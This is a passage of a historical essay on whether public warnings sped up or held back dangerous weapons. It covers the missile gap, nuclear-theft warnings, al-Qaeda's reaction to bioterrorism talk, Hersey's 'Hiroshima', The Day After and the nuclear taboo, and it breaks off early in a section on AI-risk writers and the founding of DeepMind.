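The CIA's review concluded that in 1958 Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles "while pressing toward second-generation systems". Later in the 1960s, according to the CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities*, American analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the American force. The American build-up may have provoked that effort, which would support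 Belfield's argument that the sprint was harmful. But Soviet leaders may already have intended to catch up as soon as they had a better missile.

Soviet boasting and the Air Force's interest in a larger budget did not depend on American columnists. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that "Americans believed in our power". A Soviet spy who worked for the Joint Chiefs could see the American estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what the Americans believed. The journalist Fred Kaplan recalled at the JFK Library that American analysts had previously expected 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be making so many, the analysts predicted 500 missiles instead.

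Ellsberg wrote that he had relied on "highly classified official information", so his fears did not come from Alsop's column either. According to the CIA's review, the estimates contributed to the crisis, but Soviet achievements in space and public comparisons of the two countries' forces caused it. Without the newspapers, therefore, the Air Force would still have asked for more missiles, and secret studies would still have supported the request.

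Newspapers and the campaign probably did more to weaken the people who wanted to spend less. Eisenhower could reject an Air Force request in private, but his party had to defend that restraint in an election, and Kennedy took office having promised to do better. This may have led the United States to buy more missiles, but nobody can say how many more without knowing how many Richard Nixon would have ordered if he had won.

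## Public warnings about terrorist weapons

A warning about terrorism can do harm, even if it doesn't speed up the development of any technology, by giving just one violent reader the idea of using the weapon it describes. It can also reach the people who guard dangerous materials. The physicist Theodore Taylor was counting on this when he began to speak publicly about home-made nuclear bombs.

### Taylor and McPhee

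Taylor spent his early career designing nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Taylor, 79; Atomic Bomb Builder Turned Anti-Nuke Activist*, he changed his mind about them in the mid-1960s, when a government job showed him how many there were and how easily somebody might steal nuclear material. In 1966 he warned privately that, in the near future, a small group was more likely to use a few smuggled nuclear explosives than a country was to use nuclear weapons openly in war. Shostack + Friends Blog's *I am searching for the truth as long as I can* (2004), which quotes the warning, adds that Taylor thought the threat of retaliation offered no protection against such a group.

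Taylor spent a year pressing for stricter safeguards from inside the government, without success, according to Sheff's *Theodore B. Taylor*. Sheff writes that he went public in 1966, but *Nuclear Theft*, which Taylor wrote with the lawyer Mason Willrich, came out in 1974. Most people probably heard of his fears through John McPhee, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, whose three-part profile of him began in December 1973 and became the book *The Curve of Binding Energy* the following year.

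McPhee travelled around American nuclear installations with Taylor, who explained how comparatively easy it would be to steal material and make it into a bomb. Most people in the nuclear industry saw little to worry about because they assumed a bomb-maker would have to repeat the Manhattan Project. Taylor thought he could change their minds only by going into detail, but he would not give McPhee secrets, an exact blueprint, or anything that trained criminals could not have found out for themselves.

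Those limits, and the year Taylor had spent trying to settle the matter in private, suggest that he had doubts about speaking publicly. The limits covered only the details, so a reader could still learn the general idea and have a physicist's assurance that it would work. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. An army security officer had similarly complained in 1944 that the story "Deadline" gathered public facts in one convenient place.

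However, the facts were very public. Time's *Bombs in Gilead?*, a review of McPhee's book, noted that anyone could get the locations and some floor plans of nuclear installations from the US Government Printing Office. One official pamphlet about the first atomic bombs carried a notice that the government accepted no liability for damage caused by using the information in it.

### Guards, rules and a student's paper

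Harold Feiveson, who worked with Taylor at Princeton, credits the book with being the first to raise the danger of nuclear terrorism "publicly and dramatically" (Feiveson 2005, *In Memoriam*). Some people had already thought of it. In October 1970, someone sent the city of Orlando, Florida, a letter threatening it with a nuclear bomb.

In these years, the US Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), "substantially strengthened" the requirements for transporting nuclear material and guarding nuclear plants, according to the NRC's official history. The history attributes this to a wave of terrorism, including the murder of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics, and to well-publicised warnings from nuclear experts that making a bomb was not very difficult for anyone who had the material.

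McPhee cannot have started this process. GAO, the federal government's auditing office, criticised the Atomic Energy Commission for moving slowly but recorded that it had issued new protection requirements to its contractors in June 1973, six months before the first *New Yorker* article. *Time*'s reviewer credited "Taylor and others" with prompting a Commission study that called for a federal service to protect and transport nuclear material. Taylor's work among officials probably deserves that credit as much as McPhee's writing does. The articles more likely added pressure to a reform that was already under way. The attacks may have done more to persuade officials than Taylor's public warnings, since his private warnings had failed in 1966, before the worst of the attacks.

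Defenders can also concentrate too narrowly on one threat. Blair and Brewer (1977) complained that government policy and research on nuclear terrorism had focused almost entirely on bombs made from stolen material, only one of the forms it could take. Taylor had warned about that form, and his warning may have contributed to this narrow focus as well as to the new guards and fences.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, tested part of Taylor's claim by designing an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. Xataka On's *A Princeton Student Wrote a Paper in 1977 on How to Build an Atomic Bomb* dates the episode a year later and reports that the FBI confiscated the paper and that Phillips became famous. He later campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons and ran twice for Congress.

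Xataka On calls Phillips's design functional, but nobody built it and he had no nuclear material. His paper supports Taylor's view that the information was easy to find, but has no bearing on whether the material was easy to steal. If Phillips got the idea from McPhee, or from Taylor, who had recently moved to Princeton himself, at least one person who took up the idea used it to repeat the warning.

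An expert quoted anonymously in McPhee's opening pages expected a nuclear explosion to kill a lot of people "once every four or five years". At that rate there would have been at least ten by now, but there have been none. Nicoll (2014), in *A Disco-era View of Atomic Terrorism*, suggests that security improved and that nuclear power grew less than people expected in the 1970s. Taylor's alarm was based partly on a forecast that there would soon be hundreds of times as much weapons-grade material. Because that growth didn't happen, it is harder to tell whether better security prevented such explosions.

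### The message on al-Qaeda's computer

No terrorist is known to have acted on McPhee's book. Much stronger evidence of an attention hazard comes from a computer that Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought in Kabul in late 2001 to replace his own. According to ArtsJournal (2004), he paid $1,100 for a desktop and a laptop stolen from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November, the night before the Northern Alliance took the city. Taipei Times (2002) gives $1,100 as the price of the desktop alone and says a looter took it after an American bombing raid.

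The desktop's main user had been Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, and it held nearly a thousand text documents dating back to 1997. The looter's account of where the computer came from is weak evidence on its own, but the contents support it. *The Wall Street Journal*'s report, preserved by the Politech mailing list, describes a letter on the computer addressed to Massoud, the Afghan commander killed in September 2001 by two men posing as journalists.

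On 15 April 1999 al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about chemical and biological weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on the subject and found it "undoubtedly useful". He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying that people could make them "simply with easily available materials".

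Al-Zawahiri attached a list of books and articles for someone to obtain, including articles from *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The list included at least one old warning, *Peace or Pestilence: Biological Warfare and How to Avoid It*, a popular 1949 book by the bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury. By then, al-Zawahiri was already interested in the subject.

He and Atef started a programme the next month, under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. That was very little even for al-Qaeda, which was short of money at the time. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes another memo from the computer, in which al-Zawahiri demands that a subordinate explain a $756 mobile phone bill. The whole weapons budget was about three to five times that amount.

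Al-Zawahiri had told Atef that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. They recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe to look for supplies. He failed to get what he needed and complained about the lack of funds, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, continued the work at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. The Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

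### How much the message proves

Lewis and colleagues state as fact that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme. They give this claim half a sentence, next to an equally brief one about the Geneva Protocol and Japan, but the al-Qaeda claim has much better support. A named reader in al-Qaeda wrote about the warnings privately, years before anyone outside the group saw his words, and the programme followed within weeks.

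But al-Qaeda had wanted weapons of mass destruction for years, so Atef hardly needed al-Zawahiri to convince him that they were worth having. A former member, Jamal al-Fadl, testified that he had helped arrange a $1.5 million purchase of uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994. *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (Wesley, 2005) describes an internal debate in which the group's leaders first saw such weapons as a way to deter the United States, and put Atef in charge of acquiring them. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that getting them was a religious duty.

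These accounts are consistent with the message if it is specifically about biological and chemical weapons. Wesley believes al-Qaeda was preoccupied with nuclear weapons until 1999 and may have turned to biological weapons because the nuclear effort had stalled. Swindlers had apparently sold it worthless material several times. On that reading, American officials and journalists may have helped al-Qaeda choose a method, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument, but they did not make it want to kill large numbers of people.

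In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, and George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to that attack. Pita and Gunaratna contrast al-Zawahiri's message with Tenet's account and suggest that "the enemy" may have been William Cohen, the US Defense Secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

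The link to Cohen is a guess. Al-Zawahiri did not name him, and a group that had taken up anthrax for other reasons might well have kept the picture. Al-Zawahiri wrote of concerns expressed "repeatedly", which suggests he meant American talk in general rather than one broadcast or article. He would presumably have heard much the same thing from somebody else if Cohen had said nothing. Even without any such talk, he would have known about the Tokyo attack, which no government could have kept out of the news.

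Al-Zawahiri may also have been trying to sell the project to Atef, a colleague whose support he needed. Parts of the message read like a proposal, with points about how destructive the weapons were and how hard it was to defend against them. Telling Atef that their enemy had let slip a weakness flattered both men for having spotted it. The message also refers to "what we previously discussed", so they had been talking about the subject for some time before April. This doesn't mean that al-Zawahiri invented the story about American warnings, since he had no obvious reason to credit the enemy with an idea he could have claimed as his own. But the message gives only his explanation of where the idea came from, and he wrote that explanation to persuade Atef.

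### Why no attack followed

Pita and Gunaratna emphasise how difficult the work was. A group needs specialists in several fields, and al-Qaeda repeatedly failed to recruit them. Even the American and Soviet germ warfare programmes, which had large teams, had serious problems. Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and legal privileges as a religious organisation, but its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 harmed nobody. On this view, a terrorist group that learns a weapon is possible still has nearly all the work ahead of it. However, an American commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's programme had got further than intelligence agencies had first thought.

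Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the American government's effort after the September 2001 attacks to find out whether al-Qaeda had weapons of mass destruction. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), he argues that the group's leaders chose weapons for their effect on a target, not because they were easy to acquire. The leaders ran the nuclear and anthrax projects themselves and wanted an attack on the scale of September 2001. Al-Zawahiri cancelled an attack on the New York subway with a cruder weapon in favour of "something better".

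If that is right, American talk about how easily people could make biological weapons should not have mattered much to al-Qaeda. Yet al-Zawahiri singled out ease when he described how al-Qaeda came to notice these weapons. Perhaps he wanted the most destructive weapon he thought he could get, and the warnings changed his estimate of what he could get. Mowatt-Larssen also allows that some of al-Qaeda's threats may have been bluffs or attempts to mislead its enemies. This is a good reason to doubt bin Laden's public statements, but it applies less to a private message about a reading list.

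Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, makes the strongest claims for the programme. She writes that al-Qaeda had both the ambition and the technical capability, and that only relentless pressure from the United States and its allies after 2001 prevented an attack. She treats the Sudanese uranium as genuine, whereas Wesley says that al-Fadl never learned what happened after he arranged the price. She also says that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains, but Pita and Gunaratna, who interviewed intelligence officers involved in the arrests, report that Ahmed never obtained a dangerous one. Their account of the programme in 2001 seems more reliable because it draws on Ahmed's own letters as well as the interviews.

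All of them agree that al-Qaeda wanted these weapons before the invasion, and Harmouch shows that its leaders still wrote about them long afterwards. One of her examples is the group's commentary on COVID-19, which noted how much damage "an invisible enemy" had done to the economies and armies of major countries. Al-Qaeda could have learned this from ordinary news coverage in 2020, and it would have been unreasonable to ask newspapers not to report on the pandemic.

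### The argument for saying less

Specialists in biosecurity, who try to prevent accidents and attacks involving dangerous organisms, have learned caution from cases like this one. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a guide to biosecurity on the Effective Altruism Forum, report that newcomers are told to stay away from the subject in case their speculation inspires a terrorist or a rogue state. They accept part of this reasoning. People who study biological threats probably outnumber those who want to use them, and are often better educated and more creative, so they are likely to think of more and better ideas. If they publish those ideas, their opponents may be able to use research they would otherwise have had to do themselves.

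Lewis and colleagues add that when nobody is sure how dangerous a piece of information is, underestimating the danger is the worse mistake, because it could lead to a catastrophe, while overestimating it usually causes only some delay. They also warn against trying to impose secrecy late, because a public argument about it advertises the research to any would-be attacker. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended that journals publish two studies on bird flu only without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and the resulting quarrel lasted for months and involved several governments.

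Crawford and her co-authors devote much of their guide to the harms of secrecy. Defenders do not prepare for a threat they have not heard of, and politicians do not fund defences that voters do not know they need. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing dangerous work. In 1971 a graduate student told other scientists that her laboratory planned an experiment with a tumour virus, and one of them raised objections with her supervisor. Until then, the laboratory had not fully thought through the risks. In another of their examples, investigators discovered that the Rajneeshee cult was responsible for a series of food poisonings only after one of its leaders spoke publicly and asked for an inquiry.

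They are especially troubled that somebody who calls a subject too dangerous to discuss can refuse to explain why, on the grounds that the explanation would be dangerous too. Nobody can then check whether the person is right. In 2013, scientists who believed they had found a new form of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise withheld its genetic sequence from publication. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims, including the one about antitoxins, so the secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake.

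Neither side can cite many real cases of popular writing. Crawford and her co-authors illustrate most of their points with invented diseases and countries. The botulinum and bird flu disputes concerned technical papers, which can help an attacker in ways that a television interview cannot. The al-Qaeda message is unusual because it records a reaction to ordinary public talk.

Even if American warnings did cause the programme, they may have reduced the danger overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50 per cent chance of trying to make a biological weapon and that one attempt in a hundred leads to an attack. The chance of an attack is then 0.5 per cent. Public warnings raise the chance of an attempt to 80 per cent, which by itself would raise the chance of an attack to 0.8 per cent. But if the same warnings lead laboratories to lock up their cultures and intelligence agencies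 to watch for buyers, so that only 0.6 attempts in a hundred succeed, the chance falls to

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 per cent,

slightly lower than if everybody had kept quiet. The answer depends on how much the defenders do, and on whether they needed public warnings in order to do it. Pita and Gunaratna recommend better intelligence and tighter security at laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Officials could have arranged some of that after private briefings, although Taylor's experience in 1966 suggests that private briefings are easy to ignore.

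Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages the people likely to misuse it. Crawford and her co-authors note that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of telling everyone. A public speaker cannot choose the audience but can choose what to put in the warning. Al-Zawahiri noticed the claim that biological weapons were simple to make. This was the least accurate part of what he had heard, since Aum Shinrikyo had already found them hard to make and al-Qaeda soon would too. An official who wanted money for vaccines or laboratory security could have left that claim out, or said that a rich cult had already tried and failed. Taylor could not leave out the similar claim about nuclear weapons, because his case for guarding nuclear material depended on persuading people that a bomb would be easy to make once the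 material was stolen.

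## Writing and film that may have held back nuclear use

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and many people give writers and film-makers some of the credit. Jenkins writes in the journalism magazine *Nieman Reports* that many scholars think John Hersey's magazine article "Hiroshima" may have helped prevent another nuclear attack. The test of reader, act and counterfactual is harder to pass here, because if a president never seriously considers a nuclear strike, there is no decision to trace to a book or film.

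### Hersey's "Hiroshima"

Hersey, a novelist and war correspondent, spent three weeks interviewing survivors in May 1946. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Legacy of John Hersey's "Hiroshima"*, he wanted to show readers the human cost of the bomb, which they could not learn from material censored by the occupation authorities. Unlike William Laurence, who had described the Nagasaki bomb from an aeroplane, Hersey described the Hiroshima bomb from the ground, following a clerk, a tailor's widow, two doctors, a German priest and a Japanese minister from the flash through the fires and radiation sickness.

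*The New Yorker* devoted its entire issue of 31 August 1946 to John Hersey's 30,000-word article "Hiroshima" (Raphael, 2016, *How John Hersey's Hiroshima revealed the horror of the bomb*). Newspapers reprinted it, actors read it on ABC radio over four evenings, and it came out as a book that November. The *Kirkus Reviews* reviewer could not think of another book with such a launch.

The clearest government response to John Hersey's "Hiroshima" was to arrange another article. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had helped run the wartime bomb project. According to Mitchell (2023), in *Reactions to John Hersey's Hiroshima Shook the Pro-Bomb Narrative*, he urged Henry Stimson, Secretary of War in 1945, to reply. Mother Jones reports that President Truman was also involved. Stimson's defence of the bombing appeared in *Harper's* in February 1947. He argued that the only real alternative had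 been an invasion of Japan, which might have caused more than a million American casualties. McGeorge Bundy, a future national security adviser, wrote much of the article for him. The historian Kai Bird, quoted in Reader Supported News' *John Hersey's "Hiroshima"*, says Bundy later admitted that he had no documentary evidence for the million figure.

Conant worried about future policy as well as the government's reputation. In a letter to Stimson that January, he wrote that unanswered criticism of the bombing would have weakened the military advantage the bomb gave the United States. He evidently thought public revulsion could make a threat to use the bomb less believable. His opinion carries some weight because he disliked the effect he described, but it was a prediction, and he could not point to any decision that Hersey's readers had changed.

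Surveys suggest that Stimson persuaded Americans that the 1945 bombings were justified. In August 1945, 85 per cent told Gallup that they approved of them. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the typical American still thought the bombings necessary and proper but no longer accepted the use of nuclear weapons. Hersey may have contributed to that change. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate, which gave Americans a strong reason to oppose nuclear war even if they had never thought about its victims.

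Fiske also found that when Americans imagined a nuclear war, they mostly described ruined cities and general destruction, while Hiroshima survivors spoke almost entirely about human misery. If Hersey's article had left a lasting picture in most Americans' minds, their answers would presumably have been more like the survivors'.

Truman, who controlled the bomb until 1953, was already uneasy about using it a year before Hersey's article appeared. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. One member, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids". Despite his unease, Truman kept building bombs. The American stockpile grew from nine in 1946 to about 300 in 1950, the year he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would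 continue.

### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the ABC television network broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and leaves people in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, dying of radiation sickness. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), ABC executive Brandon Stoddard had the idea after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. The film-makers turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. About 100 million people watched, a record for a television film.

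Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, hoped the film would bring them recruits, and conservatives feared it would. Several groups of researchers tried to find out whether it had changed people's minds.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found that the film did not transform opinions about armaments or nuclear war, and that President Reagan's standing rose slightly. Mel Friedman, in *Television Quarterly* (1984), reports similar results from polls for *The Washington Post* and *Time*. In Kansas City, which is destroyed in the film, support for American nuclear policy went from 52 per cent before the film to 49 per cent after it, while the share who would vote to re-elect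 Reagan rose from 44 to 47 per cent. These changes are too small to mean much, since chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference even with 500 people in each survey.

The film had more effect on viewers' feelings. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, tested 37 people who watched it in a Unitarian church, a medical school classroom or their own homes. Their average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a standard scale of 20 to 80, and depression and hostility rose too. Three days later, the 19 people still taking part were about as anxious as before the film. The other 18 had dropped out, one of them after writing "drained" on the questionnaire, so the recovery may not have been typical. *The Day After* raised men's anxiety by 11 points, compared with 14 points for men in an earlier study that showed students a film about accidents in a woodworking shop.

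Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls had missed something by asking mainly about government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. People now thought about nuclear war more and said they were more likely to take part in activities against it, especially if they had seen the film. But they also had less faith that anything they did would help. Many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched, which the researchers attributed to the publicity, though other news from that tense month may also have caused them.

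A smaller study, *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985), questioned 63 students before and after the film, along with 316 who did not see it. The viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, while the others became more favourable to nuclear warfare. None of these researchers could control who watched the film. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation, found no effect from seeing it, but did find that people who felt they had some control over politics were more likely to watch, so viewers and non-viewers differed before the film began.

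The freeze campaign also had less room to grow than its supporters hoped, because large majorities already favoured a freeze. The film may have had little effect because its audience was already frightened. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) shows that Americans' expectation of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982, the year before the film, and that the movement was already past its height.

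### Reagan's diary

Even if the film changed few voters' minds, it may have influenced President Reagan. He watched a tape at Camp David about six weeks before the broadcast. In his diary entry for 10 October, he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The following January, Reagan gave a friendlier speech about the Soviet Union, and in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles.

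The entry is better evidence than most of what survives about Wells and Szilard, because Reagan wrote it the same day. But people who quote it often leave out the end, where he says his own reaction was to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war. That was already his policy before he saw ABC's film. In a radio address in April 1982, he had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

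By November Reagan's staff were preparing to use the film themselves. In his diary on the 18th he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why the government should carry on as before. The Secretary of State, George Shultz, went on ABC straight after the film to make that argument. The White House also wrote a script for the people answering its telephones that night, which survives in the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)*. They were to tell callers that nothing mattered more to the President than preventing nuclear war. They were then to ask whether he was on the right track in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, which a frightened caller would find hard to object to.

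Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on such missiles, and the two countries did not resume negotiations for more than a year. Reagan also wanted faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against missiles, because he thought it was the best hope of preventing a war. If the film encouraged him in this, it may have made an agreement harder to reach. At their summit in Reykjavik in 1986, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Reagan refused to confine the research to laboratories.

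Several other things were pushing Reagan towards negotiation. In early November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. But he did not mention the exercise, and the most alarming intelligence about it seems to have reached him only in 1984. On the day of that entry, he attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". He and Shultz were also discussing how to set up new channels to Moscow.

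Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985 probably mattered most to the 1987 treaty. Reagan had dealt with three ailing Soviet leaders in just over four years, and none had offered anything like the concessions Gorbachev went on to make. It is very hard to imagine the treaty without him, whereas *The Day After* was probably not necessary. According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the agreement, but Meyer has since said that the telegram is a myth.

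### The nuclear taboo

Articles and films may have helped make nuclear strikes unacceptable, even if no single one prevented a strike. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, makes the best-known case for this in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why American presidents did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, since none of those opponents had any. Officials came to regard nuclear weapons as a different kind of weapon, one that a civilised country did not use first.

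Tannenwald traces this taboo partly to public revulsion. Worldwide protests against nuclear testing followed the horror of Hiroshima, particularly after fallout from an American test in 1954 poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Governments without nuclear weapons took up the cause at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union encouraged it for its own reasons. At first American leaders mostly worried about what allies and voters would think. In her account, many later came to share the aversion.

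Her best evidence comes from officials who found the taboo a nuisance. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a secret meeting that "somehow or other the tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. The minutes are good evidence that public feeling was limiting what the government thought it could do, because neither man had any reason to invent a restraint he wanted to remove.

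They do not prove that the taboo decided the matter. American commanders in Korea had few targets suited to an atomic bomb and wanted to save their limited stock for a possible war in Europe. The Soviet Union, North Korea's ally, also had a few bombs. About half of the Americans Gallup polled in November 1951 favoured using atomic bombs on military targets in Korea. Another political scientist, T. V. Paul, calls non-use a tradition rather than a taboo. He argues that leaders keep to it largely because they fear for their country's reputation and do not want to set a precedent.

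Concern about how other governments would react may be enough to restrain a leader who feels no moral aversion to using nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, says in a 2022 interview (Hear This Idea, *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*) that if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, it would break the taboo and might lose the goodwill of neutral countries such as China and India.

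The contribution of popular writing is difficult to separate from that of protests, diplomacy and fallout. One small piece of evidence comes from a study of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki, August 1945*, a documentary that used Japanese footage the American government had kept classified for years. Granberg and Faye (1972), in *Sensitizing People by Making the Abstract Concrete*, found that people who saw it wanted a greater provocation before they would consider nuclear war justified, and would tolerate fewer casualties. That is close to the effect Hersey's admirers claim for his article. The effect may not last, given how quickly viewers of *The Day After* calmed down.

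### Would Americans approve a strike?

If the taboo were strong among ordinary Americans, most would reject a nuclear strike even when it would work better than the alternatives. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in "Atomic Aversion" (2013). Each person in their survey read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the President could try to destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The number of civilian deaths was the same for both, but the chance of success varied.

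When both kinds of missile had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When conventional missiles had only a 45 per cent chance, just over half did. In a version that asked whether people would approve if the President had already ordered a nuclear strike, about 77 per cent said they would. The researchers concluded that most Americans judge nuclear weapons by how useful they are. Those who objected mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead to an attack on the United States or its allies.

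In "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave survey respondents a modern version of Truman's choice in 1945. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The President can march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb. In another version, the bomb would kill two million people, or a hundred Iranians for every American soldier saved, and about 48 per cent still preferred it. In both versions, around 60 per cent said they would approve of the strike if the President ordered it.

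A third group read that conventional bombing would kill the 100,000 civilians, and about 67 per cent preferred it to the march on Tehran. That was about 11 points higher than in the first group, a rough measure of how much the word "nuclear" put people off. The gap suggests that Americans have some special aversion to nuclear weapons, but that it is weak compared with their wish to save American soldiers.

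Later studies have mostly qualified these results without overturning them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the version with conventional bombing and found less support when people had first thought about law and ethics. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that people were less willing to support a nuclear strike after reading vivid details of what it would do. This matters for the argument about Hersey because most of the earlier respondents had seen little more than a death toll. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in Britain, France and Israel and found that many people there were also willing to choose a nuclear strike if it offered a military advantage.

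The surveys are also an imperfect test of Tannenwald's theory, which is mainly about leaders. Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 war games from 1958 to 1972 in which American officials and officers played out international crises, and found them very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Officials may have absorbed the taboo more deeply than voters have, or they may have better understood what could follow a nuclear strike. Either way, the public probably would not be a reliable check on a president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon.

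### Using weapons and building them

Public revulsion has had much less effect on the number of nuclear weapons than on their use. The American stockpile grew to about 31,000 by 1967, while Tannenwald believes the taboo was taking hold. The freeze campaign aimed directly at production and had the support of more than three-quarters of Americans, but both superpowers kept building. A government could give way on use and not on production because officials could tell a frightened public, as Reagan did after *The Day After*, that they were building the weapons so that nobody would ever use them.

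The neutron bomb, a small warhead designed to kill soldiers with radiation while doing less damage to buildings, is a partial exception. In June 1977 Walter Pincus of *The Washington Post* reported that money for it was hidden in an energy budget. People protested across Western Europe, West Germany's government hesitated to accept the weapon, and in April 1978 President Carter postponed production. Reagan ordered it to go ahead in 1981. Pincus's story probably helped to delay the weapon by about three years, a larger effect than anyone has shown for a text that sped one up. But engineers had already developed the warhead, and Carter postponed only its production and deployment.

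The evidence that public feeling has restrained nuclear use is stronger than the evidence that popular writing has led to nuclear weapons being built sooner. Eisenhower and Dulles complained privately about the restraint, whereas Laurence's newspaper story, the best case of acceleration so far, saved the Soviet Union very little time. The case for restraint is weaker when only single works are compared. A known reader acted on Laurence's story, but nobody has found a president who read Hersey or watched *The Day After* and then decided against a nuclear strike he would otherwise have ordered.

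## Warnings about AI and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Some of the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, had read or met writers who warned that AI might kill everyone. Both companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost anything a human mind can. Their history is easier to check than Szilard's because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many of the founders' early emails public.

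### Yudkowsky, Thiel and DeepMind

According to MIRI, the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine would be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe, and the institute took up that problem instead.

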